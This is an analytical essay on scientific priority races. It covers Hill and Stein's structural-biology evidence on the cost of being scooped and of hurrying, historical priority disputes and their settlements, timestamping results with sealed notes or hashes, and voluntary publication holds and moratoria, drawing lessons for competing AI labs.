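Simple models of pre-emption assume that whoever publishes second gets nothing. If the real loss is smaller, researchers have less reason to hurry. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the loss in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

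### What the losing team gets

Scientists who lose a race often drop their project without publishing, so there is usually no record of their work. Structural biology is an exception, because journals require scientists to upload each structure to an archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive normally keeps the structure secret until the paper appears two to six months later, or releases it after a year if no paper appears. Researchers can use the deposit and release dates to identify cases where two teams finished the same work without seeing each other's.

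Hill and Stein counted a race whenever one team had deposited its structure before a rival's structure of the same or a very similar protein became public. The team whose structure came out first won. They left out races where the releases were less than two weeks apart. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure a week before Leiden did and had it released two months earlier. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

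On average, losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning papers over five years, or about 44% of the pair's combined citations. Losing also cut a paper's chance of appearing in a top-ten journal from 32% to about 26%. About 85% of losing teams still published, compared with 88% of winners.

Coming second, rather than being a weaker team, probably caused most of the loss. Winners came from top-50 universities slightly more often (28% against 22%), but their structures were no better, and controlling for experience, past publications and university rank hardly changed the results.

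Differences in where the papers were published accounted for about three-quarters of the loss in citations. When Hill and Stein compared winners and losers within the same journal, the gap shrank to 4%. The loss also grew with delay, from nothing for papers released within a month of the winner's to about half for those released eight months later, although some of the later teams may have chosen to take longer.

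Reputation sometimes mattered more than priority. When a well-regarded team published before a little-known one, it received 65% of the two papers' citations. When the little-known team published first, it received only 46%, less than the well-regarded team.

Scientists on losing teams also received 20% fewer citations to their other work over the next five years, and newcomers among them received 34% fewer. These newcomers were 12% less likely to publish again in the life sciences. These effects were smaller and less certain after ten years.

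Teams that learned before finishing that they had lost could change their work more than teams that had already deposited their structures. They took 1.4 years longer, added more structures, and wrote more about what the protein does. Some used the winner's structure to help solve their own. The citation gap for teams that learned early was still 28%. Buckmaster and Alpöge responded similarly after September by moving on to the version of Navier-Stokes that OpenAI had left open.

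### What scientists expect to lose

In 2019, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. The 822 who replied estimated the chance that a rival would publish first, and what would happen to their own paper if the rival's appeared in *Science*. The middle column below covers the real cases most like this scenario, in which a team lost soon after depositing its structure and one of the rivals published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

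| | All cases | Cases like the survey's | Scientists' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance that the loser still publishes | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Fall in journal rank (standard deviations) | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Loss of citations | 21% | 14% | 59% |

The scientists were too pessimistic on every count. Multiplying the chance of losing by the loss of citations gives an expected loss of about 16% using their estimates, and about 1% in the comparable cases. Some of this gap may arise because scientists feel scooped by papers that overlap with theirs in ways the archive cannot detect. Only 9% of those invited replied, and worried scientists may have been more likely to reply.

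Overestimating the loss from being second can lead a researcher to publish too early. In the earlier example of pre-emption, another week of work would make a paper 5% more valuable, but there was a 10% chance that a rival would publish first. If a beaten paper keeps 79% of its value, as the measured citation loss suggests, waiting is worth 1.03 times as much as publishing now. If the researcher expects it to keep only 41%, as the survey suggests, waiting appears to be worth only 0.99 times as much, so the researcher publishes a week too early.

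### What haste does to the work

In a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein used the same archive to test whether competition makes research worse. They first estimated how important each structure would have looked before anyone solved it, by predicting each paper's citations from facts known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explained only about 18% of the variation in citation rank, but this was enough to separate promising structures from obscure ones.

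Hill and Stein then compared structures at the 10th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 90th. The structures predicted to be more important were over 60% more likely to be in a race. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years from data collection to deposit. The quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Hill and Stein measured quality by the detail in the X-ray data, how well the finished model matched data the scientists had set aside, and how many of its angles were physically implausible.

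Most of the quality gap remained when Hill and Stein accounted for each of two other possible causes. Important proteins might be harder to solve, as larger proteins usually are, but controlling for size reduced the gap by only about a tenth. About three-quarters of the gap remained among structures from the same lab head, so it can't be explained mainly by careless scientists choosing important proteins.

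The best test comes from structural-genomics groups, which had public funding to map as many proteins as possible and less interest in being first. They published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. Their work was also of lower quality on more important structures, but the decline was about 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 among other scientists. Difficulty alone should have produced equally steep declines in both groups, so Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate because the structural-genomics groups may also have cared a little about priority.

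Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists about an imaginary project in an experiment. Those told that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, while those told that a rival was unlikely said 17 months. The first group planned only slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower. In a wider survey of more than 8,000 researchers, competition shortened planned projects in every field covered, including condensed-matter physics and social psychology. People may not behave as they say they will, but Hill and Stein assigned the scenarios at random, so differences in project difficulty can't explain these answers.

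Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to start again with new crystals. The first improvement took an average of 3.1 years. Hill and Stein put the cost of this repeated work at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. The range is wide because the total depends on which repeats they count and what each one cost. The estimate also assumes that scientists repeated the work because the first team had hurried.

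Haste can also make findings less reliable. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated a population of scientists who choose how much data to collect and compete to be first with a statistically significant result. They also described this model in *Competition for priority and the cultural evolution of research strategies* (2019). A larger sample makes a study more informative but takes longer to collect, so a rival is more likely to publish first. Scientists copy the strategies that succeed, so over time samples shrink and results become less reliable, without anyone having to decide to be careless.

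A simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, but an experiment with people provides some support. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) reports a laboratory game in which players gathered less information when they were competing to be first.

### Rewarding the runner-up

Some journals have tried to reduce the pressure through scoop protection, a promise to consider a paper even if a rival has recently published the same result. In 2017 the editors of *eLife* wrote that they should not penalise a paper because a similar one had appeared "a few weeks or months earlier". *PLOS Biology* adopted a formal scoop protection policy in 2018.

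No one seems to have directly measured whether these policies have made scientists slow down. In the simulation by Tiokhin and colleagues, a larger reward for second place reduced the harm from competition, as did requiring more work to set up each study. Tiokhin said in Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science* that scoop protection was not enough by itself to produce a reliable literature.

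The Protein Data Bank results are another reason to expect some benefit, because if most of the citation loss comes from journals, journals can remove much of it by accepting more second papers. But they may not want to. One publisher agreed to give Hill and Stein its data only if it stayed anonymous, because it worried about public evidence that it published scooped papers.

Crystallographers once had stronger protection. A team that announced it had crystallised a protein could usually expect others to let it solve the structure, so it could take its time. Hill and Stein note that such a rule keeps teams competing while success is uncertain, when several attempts improve the chance that one succeeds, and ends the competition once careful work matters more. But as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained, the rule became too hard to enforce. AI labs working through a shrinking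 list of famous problems would probably struggle to keep a similar rule.

Some of the pressure to race therefore seems removable, at least among academics. Better information could correct exaggerated fears, and journals could reduce the actual loss from being second. But nobody appears to have tested whether scientists who learn the true figures take more time over their work. The career losses are also real, especially for newcomers, so young scientists have some reason to worry about losing a race.

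### Why the figures may not apply to AI labs

Structural biology covers thousands of discoveries, most of which never make the news, while AI labs have been racing for a few famous results, so the average loss in structural biology is a poor guide to what an AI lab would lose. The survey comparison suggests that losing does more harm when the result is prominent, since losers in the comparable cases fell 1.2 standard deviations in journal rank, about six times the average. They lost no more citations than average, but citations matter less to a lab that wants headlines and investors.

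A second protein structure is also more useful than a second proof. It confirms the first through a separate experiment, which Hill and Stein suggest may earn the losing paper more attention than it would get in a theoretical field such as pure mathematics. A proof that a computer has already checked in Lean needs even less confirmation. A second proof can still be valuable if it is shorter or uses a new idea, as the simpler proofs about Landau-Siegel zeros were.

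Scoop protection also needs an institution that controls the reward. Journal editors can publish a second team's paper in a good journal, but OpenAI and Anthropic announce results on their own websites, and no journal editor can make newspapers cover the second announcement as prominently as the first.

The labs could more easily copy the Protein Data Bank's system of confidential deposits. If OpenAI and Anthropic had each sent a neutral archive its proof that VP and VNP differ as soon as the proof was finished, the dates would have shown whether OpenAI already had its proof when Anthropic published. A lab could then spend a month making a proof readable and still be able to show that it had found the result independently. Such deposits would make it safer to delay publication, but they would not slow the training of new models.

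Haste may also do different kinds of harm. Lean can catch most errors in a rushed proof, so mathematicians mainly lose a clear explanation. A lab that hurries may cut safety testing. Other people can repair a poor protein structure later, but they cannot necessarily repair the result of a rushed training run or release. Hill and Stein expect haste to lower quality where quality comes from steady effort, and less so where it depends on unpredictable breakthroughs. Running more safety tests fits the case of steady effort fairly well, but finding a reliable way to align a model may depend more on breakthroughs, in which case extra time would help less predictably.

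## How earlier priority disputes were settled

Scientists competing for the same credit have sometimes reached agreement, usually with help. In three of the four disputes below, over evolution, the AIDS virus and the human genome, other people arranged for the rivals to share the credit. Nobody succeeded in doing this in the oldest dispute, over calculus.

### Newton, Leibniz and the calculus

Isaac Newton developed his version of calculus in the mid-1660s, but for decades he showed it mainly to correspondents. Gottfried Leibniz developed his own in Paris between 1672 and 1676 and published it in 1684. *The Newton–Leibniz Calculus Controversy, 1708–1730* (Guicciardini, 2017) reports that historians now agree on this order of events and that Leibniz worked independently.

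Newton and Leibniz began on good terms. On October 24, 1676, Newton answered a letter from Leibniz through Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society. Two days later, he wrote to Oldenburg again, worried that he had been too severe about some slips by Leibniz, and praised Leibniz's "goodness and ingenuity". When one of Newton's followers accused Leibniz of plagiarism in 1699, Hans Sloane of the Royal Society sent Leibniz reassurances through another mathematician, and the matter soon died down.

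The dispute between Newton and Leibniz over the calculus revived in 1708, when John Keill, an Oxford mathematician, wrote in the Royal Society's journal that Leibniz had published Newton's method under a new name and notation. Leibniz, a fellow of the Society, demanded that it protect him. In March 1712 the Society appointed a committee, which Newton, the Society's president, secretly guided.

The committee's findings fill only three pages in the Royal Society's *Report of the committee of the Royall Society for inspecting the Books* and appeared in print with a much longer selection of letters. Newton chose the extracts and wrote the preface and the slanted footnotes. The committee named Newton the "first inventor", and the published volume strongly suggested that Leibniz had taken the method from him, an accusation that Guicciardini considers unjust.

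Leibniz replied anonymously in 1713, quoting the verdict of an unnamed, supposedly unbiased mathematician who was in fact his ally Johann Bernoulli. Newton then published an anonymous review of the volume he had largely written himself. Leibniz died in 1716, and their followers kept up the quarrel for several more years.

Neither side slowed down. They challenged each other with difficult problems, some of which led to new mathematics. Bernoulli also found an error in Newton's *Principia*, which Newton corrected in time for the second edition. But the two communities learned less from each other. Before 1708 some British mathematicians had worked in Leibniz's notation. Afterwards, the British largely ignored partial differential calculus, an important technique that Leibniz's followers were developing, until the second half of the century. The quarrel was probably not the only cause, since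 Newton's followers also wanted to solve different problems, such as the motion of the tides, for which their own methods worked better.

### Darwin and Wallace

Charles Darwin had been working on natural selection for about 20 years when he received an essay from Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist collecting specimens in what is now Indonesia. Wallace had reached nearly the same theory, that species change because individuals with useful traits leave more offspring. On June 18, 1858, Darwin wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell that all his originality "will be smashed".

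Darwin could prove that he had taken nothing from Wallace. The botanist Joseph Hooker had read Darwin's 1844 sketch of the theory years earlier, and Darwin had sent a summary to Asa Gray, an American botanist, in 1857. He was less sure that he could decently publish now. In his letter to Lyell of June 25, he asked whether receiving Wallace's essay "ties my hands". In a postscript the next day, he objected that he would be publishing only because of "privately knowing that Wallace is in the field". OpenAI also acted on private news of a rival in September 2026, but Darwin had done his work long before he heard from Wallace.

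Lyell and Hooker settled the question for Darwin. On July 1 they presented the Linnean Society, a London natural history society, with extracts from Darwin's manuscript and his letter to Gray, followed by Wallace's essay. *From J. D. Hooker and Charles Lyell to the Linnean Society* says they were considering "the interests of science generally" as well as the two men's claims to priority. The Friends of Darwin blog post *01-Jul-1858* argues that they mainly wanted to protect their friend's claim. That seems likely. They wrote that both men had placed their papers "unreservedly" in their hands, but Wallace had said nothing about publication, and asking him would have taken months.

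Wallace learned of the arrangement after the papers were in print. According to notes in Epsilon, an online collection of scientists' letters, he was pleased and wrote to his mother that he could now expect to know these eminent men when he came home. He was much less well known than Darwin and gained a good deal from appearing beside him. Lyell and Hooker could not have known how Wallace would react, and a more jealous man might have objected.

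The settlement made Darwin work faster. He had been writing a very long book, which he might have finished between 1859 and 1861. On July 5, he was already asking Hooker by letter how long a shorter version should be. That version became *On the Origin of Species*, published in November 1859.

### Gallo, Montagnier and HIV

In May 1983 a team at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, including Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, Jean-Claude Chermann and Luc Montagnier, reported a new virus they suspected of causing AIDS. They sent samples to Robert Gallo's laboratory at the US National Cancer Institute, for research use only. In April 1984 the US government announced that Gallo had found the probable cause of AIDS, a virus he gave a different name. The government applied for a patent on a blood test the same day and received it in 1985, while an earlier French application was still pending.

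Genetic comparisons then showed that the two viruses were almost identical, far more alike than viruses from two unrelated patients usually are. The Pasteur Institute sued the US government in December 1985. The two sides were now fighting over money as well as credit, because the patent holder would collect royalties on every test sold. They could not agree on a name for the virus until an international committee chose a neutral one, HIV, in 1986.

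Jonas Salk, who had developed the first polio vaccine, acted as a go-between. On March 31, 1987, President Ronald Reagan and the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, announced a settlement. The two sides would share credit for discovering the AIDS virus and rights to the blood test. Each would keep 20% of its royalties and put 80% into a common pool. A quarter of the pool would pay for AIDS research and education, mainly in poorer countries, and the two sides would split the rest equally. Gallo and Montagnier also signed a chronology of the discovery, which both sides promised not to contradict.

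The royalty terms lasted longer than the chronology. In 1989 *Chicago Tribune* reporter John Crewdson published a long investigation into the origin of Gallo's virus. In 1991 Gallo accepted that the virus had probably come from the French samples, which had contaminated his cultures. In 1994 the US government acknowledged that its scientists had used the French virus to make their test, and agreed to give the Pasteur Institute a larger share of the royalties.

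The Nobel committee was not bound by earlier settlements of the dispute over who discovered HIV. In 2008 it gave half of the medicine prize to Barré-Sinoussi and Montagnier for the discovery, and nothing to Gallo or Chermann. More than 700 doctors and scientists, including Gallo, supported a campaign to recognise Chermann.

Research continued throughout the dispute. US regulators licensed the first HIV blood test in March 1985 and the first AIDS drug, AZT, in March 1987, the month of the settlement. Nobody would have wanted to slow work on an epidemic that was killing thousands of people, so this case can't show whether the two sides could have agreed to a slowdown.

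### The two human genomes

The Human Genome Project, an international programme funded mainly by governments and charities, started in 1990 and planned to read all three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon called Celera, that would finish the job in about three years and sell access to the data. The public project mapped large pieces of DNA first and then read each one, while Celera broke up the whole genome at once, read millions of short fragments and used computers to assemble them.

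The public project responded by speeding up. It moved its completion date to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001, then brought the draft forward to the spring of 2000. It also released new data within a day, which helped Celera because the company kept its own data private and could add the public data to it.

The two sides discussed joining forces in December 1999. The talks failed, largely because Celera had only its data to sell and wanted exclusive commercial rights to the combined data for several years. The rivals in the other three disputes never came this close to ending the race itself.

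A more modest agreement succeeded. The White House wanted the public argument to stop, and Ari Patrinos, who ran the US Department of Energy's part of the project, invited Venter and Francis Collins, the head of the public project's US effort, to talk at his home. They agreed to announce their drafts together, which only required them to choose a date and share a stage. On June 26, 2000, both stood beside President Bill Clinton at the White House, with the British prime minister, Tony Blair, joining by satellite, although neither team had finished.

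The quarrel resumed over publication. The two teams had planned to publish together in *Science*, but leaders of the public project objected when the journal let Celera keep its data on its own website and restrict how others used the data. They took their paper to *Nature* instead, and the two papers appeared a day apart in February 2001. A year later Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, three leaders of the public project, argued that Celera had not assembled the genome independently, because it had used public data in a form that preserved much of the information about where each piece belonged. Celera's scientists denied this.

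The joint announcement did not slow the public project, which declared the genome complete in April 2003 with about 92% of it read. Celera did shift from selling genome data to developing drugs, but for commercial reasons, since it was hard to charge for a sequence when a rival was giving one away.

### What the settlements divided

| Dispute | Who arranged terms | What the rivals divided | Pace of work |
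|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | Nobody; Newton guided the inquiry | Nothing | Continued on both sides |
| Natural selection | Lyell and Hooker | Credit for announcing the theory | Darwin sped up |
| HIV | Two governments, helped by Salk | Credit and royalties | Continued |
| Human genome | Patrinos and the White House | A joint announcement | The public project had already sped up, and continued |

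These cases broadly support the idea that rivals can share credit if a third party arranges it. The third parties were hardly neutral, though. Lyell and Hooker were Darwin's friends. The US government was the defendant in the HIV lawsuit, and it was paying for much of the public genome project. They succeeded because they controlled something the rivals wanted, such as a place on the Linnean Society's programme, a share of patent royalties or a ceremony with the president. The Royal Society could have offered Leibniz a fair hearing, but Newton controlled the hearing. In September 2026 no third party arranged a settlement, so OpenAI made its offers to Buckmaster directly.

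The French and American institutes agreed to share royalties despite their distrust, and they kept doing so through years of accusations. This was probably because anyone can count royalties and a court can enforce a contract. Their agreed history of the discovery was much more fragile because a reporter who hadn't signed the agreement could investigate it. An agreement to slow down AI training would be easier to keep if its terms resembled the royalty terms, such as a limit on computing power that an outsider could measure.

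It is also true that such settlements don't slow the work, but this is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because nobody in these disputes asked for a slowdown. The rivals also settled late, when Darwin had his theory, both laboratories had the virus and both genome teams had most of a draft. Dividing the credit at that point did not require them to give up any further discoveries. Labs negotiating a slowdown would have to give up work they had not yet done, without knowing its value. The closest parallel is the failed talks between Celera and the public project, where an agreement would have required each side to change how it worked.

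As with the labs' recent contests, rivals who quietly agreed to wait for each other are probably missing from the famous cases.

### Proving a date without giving away the result

Scientists have long looked for a way to delay publication without losing priority. In 1676 Newton stated his claim to the calculus in a Latin sentence, but his letter for Leibniz gave only a count of each letter in that sentence. In a transcription from Purdue University, the count begins "6a 2c d", for six *a*'s, two *c*'s and so on. The sentence means that, given any equation involving changing quantities, one can find their rates of change, and vice versa.

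Futility Closet (2024), a blog about historical curiosities, notes that Robert Hooke and Galileo used the same trick. Newton's list was at most evidence that he had a method, because the sentence it encoded states what he could do but not how. The blog therefore goes too far in arguing that the list proved he had established the fundamental theorem of calculus by that date. A patient reader could also rearrange the letters into a different claim. Some copies of Newton's letter give eight *t*'s, although the sentence contains nine, so the device depended on careful counting.

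In 1701 Johann Bernoulli sent the French Academy of Sciences a sealed note containing his full solution to a problem that his brother Jakob had posed. His instructions were to open it only after Jakob's own solution had appeared, so neither brother could copy from the other. According to the French science magazine Pour la Science (2013), the first note under the Academy's regular procedure dates from 1735, and there were more than 18,000 by 2012. Depositors asked to open or withdraw only a small fraction of them, perhaps because most depositors never faced a rival claim.

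The Académie des sciences sets out its rules for sealed notes in the *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004). Staff write the date and a number on the note, in a register and on the author's receipt. An author may deposit up to two notes a year and must wait two years before asking the Academy to open one. Otherwise, the Academy may open it after a century. The Academy still receives about 50 notes a year, according to The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*.

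The notes have sometimes established priority very well. The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin deposited one in February 1940 while serving in the French army, and died a few months later. When the Academy opened it in 2000, mathematicians recognised him as a pioneer in the theory of random motion. But a sealed note can only show when a claim was made, not whether it is true. In 1903 and 1904 the physicist René Blondlot deposited sealed notes before publishing several of his papers on "N-rays", a form of radiation that turned out not to exist.

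The present counterpart is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. It suits Lean proofs particularly well, because the author can later show both that the file is old and that the proof is correct. The steps are:

1. Run the proof through Lean and check that it has no gaps. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, so the author must make sure that none remain, and that the proof relies on no unusual assumptions.
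2. Put every file into one archive, along with the versions of Lean and its mathematical library, the authors' names and a plain statement of the theorem. Keep exact copies, because changing even a comma will change the fingerprint.
3. Calculate the fingerprint with a standard method such as SHA-256. The result is 64 characters long, whether the proof has ten lines or several million. Nobody has published a practical way to reconstruct the file from it, or to make a different file with the same fingerprint.
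4. Send the fingerprint to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both with its own digital key. The author can also post it publicly, so that many people have a copy. The proof itself stays private.
5. Release the archive when the paper is ready. Anyone can then recalculate the fingerprint, compare it with the dated one and run Lean on the proof. A mathematician still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one the author claims to have proved.

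A claim without a proof needs more protection than a proof. If an author fingerprinted only the words "Euler, smooth force", a rival could try likely phrases until one matched, so the author would have to add a long string of random characters. Somebody could also deposit two opposite claims, that fluids always stay smooth and that they can blow up, and reveal only the right one. This trick fails with a complete proof, since nobody can prove both claims.

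Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean proof of their Euler result on August 22, ten days before OpenAI heard the rumour. If they had timestamped it that day, they could have spent the following weeks writing a readable paper and still proved when they had the result. OpenAI might still have received more press coverage. A timestamp also could not have shown whether OpenAI had learned anything from their work. The dispute between Newton and Leibniz had the same problem because it was about copying as well as dates.

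When physicists withheld papers on nuclear fission in 1940, dated receipts from journals recorded their priority. A cryptographic fingerprint of a paper can support an agreement to delay publication in much the same way, but it can't prove that somebody did no work in the meantime.

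## When researchers agreed to hold back work while competing

Physicists in 1939, molecular biologists in 1974, flu researchers in 2012 and the organisers of a 2015 meeting on editing human embryos all asked their competitors to hold back research that looked dangerous. The physicists held back only their papers and continued their experiments, while the others called for a moratorium on the work itself.

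### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1946

In fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy. After chemists in Berlin discovered this in December 1938, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, saw that it might lead to a bomb. If each split also released two or more neutrons, these could split other nuclei in a chain reaction.

Szilard had worried about chain reactions for years. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history based on letters and interviews, describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and disliked the idea of secrecy.

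In January 1939 Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose team was working on the same problem, but said only that he might send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie on other business and mentioned that he was studying fission too, but did not bring up secrecy. The French team could reasonably expect Fermi to publish first if they waited. After several weeks without a cable, they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

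The Columbia group had found the same thing independently. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with his colleagues, and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. On March 31, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Laboratories would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing until it was clear that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. British physicists and another American group, in Washington, promised their support. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep such important results secret.

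Joliot-Curie refused. He and his colleagues believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French team might struggle to raise money for the nuclear power industry they hoped to develop. An American news report had also wrongly suggested that the Washington group made their discovery before them.

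On April 7 they sent *Nature* their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). After it appeared, scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both began official research on uranium. The Columbia group gave up withholding its results and published too.

In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the bomb project, Smyth suggests a simpler reason for the refusal. He says the *Physical Review* had published one letter, sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart's longer list is more convincing because he drew on the recollections of the French team. On either account, the French did not believe their competitors were holding back.

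When war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly did not. Szilard withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded a few others to do the same. He also suggested paying young physicists extra for not publishing, since they had not yet built reputations. The government committee he approached did almost nothing.

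In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published a paper showing that uranium turns into a new element, neptunium, when neutrons strike it. They had not realised that this was the first step towards plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. Physicists as far away as Britain protested against the publication. Around the same time Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began writing to journal editors on behalf of a committee of the National Research Council. Editors would send him any paper they were unsure about publishing, and he would send it to a few physicists, who decided whether it should be printed. Breit told the editors that he expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit.

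Within weeks, American papers on fission had almost stopped appearing. Smyth stressed that the arrangement was purely voluntary. It was still nominally in force in June 1945, although by then most physicists were doing war work and had few papers to submit. In *Gregory Breit*, an interview recorded by Weart (1975), Breit recalled some scepticism and said he had left Szilard out of the group because some colleagues were prejudiced against him. That may help explain why Breit succeeded with a plan so much like Szilard's.

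One of the withheld papers reported signs of plutonium, then known only as element 94. The *Physical Review* received it on January 28, 1941. Its authors were Glenn Seaborg, Joseph Kennedy, Arthur Wahl and McMillan, whose neptunium paper had caused the protests. In March, Seaborg, Wahl and Kennedy submitted a second paper confirming the discovery.

APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reports that in March 1946 the journal's editor, John Tate, gathered 18 withheld letters and articles, whose authors all wanted to publish. He asked the president of the American Physical Society, Edward Condon, whether to go ahead. Condon agreed that more delay would only hold up research, but wanted every possible check because of what he called "spy scare hysteria".

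Both plutonium papers appeared in April 1946. The earlier one, Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues' *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (1946), was printed with a note giving its date of receipt and explaining that it had been "voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war". Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. They lost little credit by waiting five years to publish, though it helped that no competitor had published the discovery in the meantime.

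The secrecy did not slow the physicists who kept it. They went on working with government money, and Breit thought many had joined the bomb project partly to advance their careers. But the secrecy may have slowed Germany's work. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but a senior colleague persuaded him to do so. German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon, and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of.

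### Recombinant DNA and the race for insulin

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course about a planned experiment that would put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. An instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Two years later John Morrow, another student in the laboratory, carried out a landmark gene-splicing experiment with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Concern about biological hazards had kept Mertz from doing that experiment, and she probably lost a share of the credit because she held back while others did not.

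By the summer of 1973 biologists could join DNA from almost any two organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. A committee chaired by Berg published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, these were:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it
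- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply) or to other viral DNA.

The letter also asked scientists to weigh carefully any experiment that linked animal DNA to a plasmid. It called for an international meeting and for safety guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research.

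About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. James Watson, who had been on Berg's committee, now wanted to end the moratorium without the strict rules one working group proposed. After three and a half days of argument, the scientists agreed that most work could resume with precautions matched to its risk, and only four or five people voted against the final statement. The NIH adopted it as interim rules within a day and issued full guidelines in June 1976.

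The voluntary moratorium lasted about seven months. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a US bioethics commission, reports no known violations during that time. Nobody was assigned to look for them, so some could have gone unnoticed. But Johnson, a research executive at the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote in *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) that his organisation had stopped work too.

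The race to clone the insulin gene tested the later rules much harder. It promised a new source of insulin for people with diabetes, and no one had yet cloned any mammal's gene. A UCSF team led by William Rutter and Howard Goodman was competing with Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, among others. The guidelines allowed scientists to insert mammalian genes only into plasmids that the NIH director had certified. The most effective one, pBR322, came from Boyer's laboratory at UCSF and was still awaiting certification. In 1977 events went as follows:

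- **January 15–17:** An NIH committee provisionally approved pBR322. The news reached Axel Ullrich of the UCSF team by telephone, and he began using it.
- **February 4:** Ullrich and his colleagues learned that approval was not certification. They made no new clones but went on growing and examining the ones they had.
- **March 2:** Ullrich confirmed that he had cloned the rat insulin gene.
- **March 19:** He destroyed the bacteria that contained it.
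- **April 18:** The NIH certified a less effective plasmid, pMB9.
- **May 9:** The team submitted a paper to *Science* saying that it had used pMB9.
- **May 23:** Rutter and Goodman announced the result at a press conference.
- **July 7:** The NIH certified pBR322.

The group submitted the paper only three weeks after pMB9 was certified. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were questioning the group's surprising speed, and that a Harvard group was taking much longer on similar experiments.

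A federal judge later explained the speed. Ruling in 1995 on the University of California's suit against Eli Lilly over insulin patents, the judge found that the team had knowingly broken the guidelines after February 4 and that the data in the *Science* paper came from the pBR322 experiments. The pieces of insulin DNA in the paper matched those in Ullrich's notebook. Gilbert, who had been a competitor, presented this evidence as an expert witness, but Ullrich himself agreed that one of the matches was very unlikely to be chance.

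Money was involved as well as priority. In March 1977 Goodman was negotiating with the biotechnology company Genentech. His notes of a call on March 15 read, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

Rutter testified that he told the NIH's deputy director about the breach informally in March, and that they decided against a formal disclosure. The head of UCSF's own safety committee heard rumours from a technician in May. The public learned of it only on September 30, from the *Science* reporter Nicholas Wade. Senate hearings followed, but the UCSF and NIH investigations ended with no further action. Congress had been considering strict laws on recombinant DNA that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach might have helped pass them. The NIH wanted to avoid such laws, so it also stood to lose from publicity.

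UCSF kept the credit for cloning the first mammalian gene. In *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, Lourie (1997), writing for the appeals court, reversed the ruling that the university's insulin patents were unenforceable. The university still lost its claims under the patent based on the cloning work, because the patent described the DNA for rat insulin but not for human insulin. *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) recounts that Genentech had meanwhile become the first organisation to synthesise and patent human insulin.

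The breach did no physical harm, since tests showed that pBR322 was safer than the alternatives. But if the judge was right about the data, breaking the rules let the team publish within weeks of pMB9's certification.

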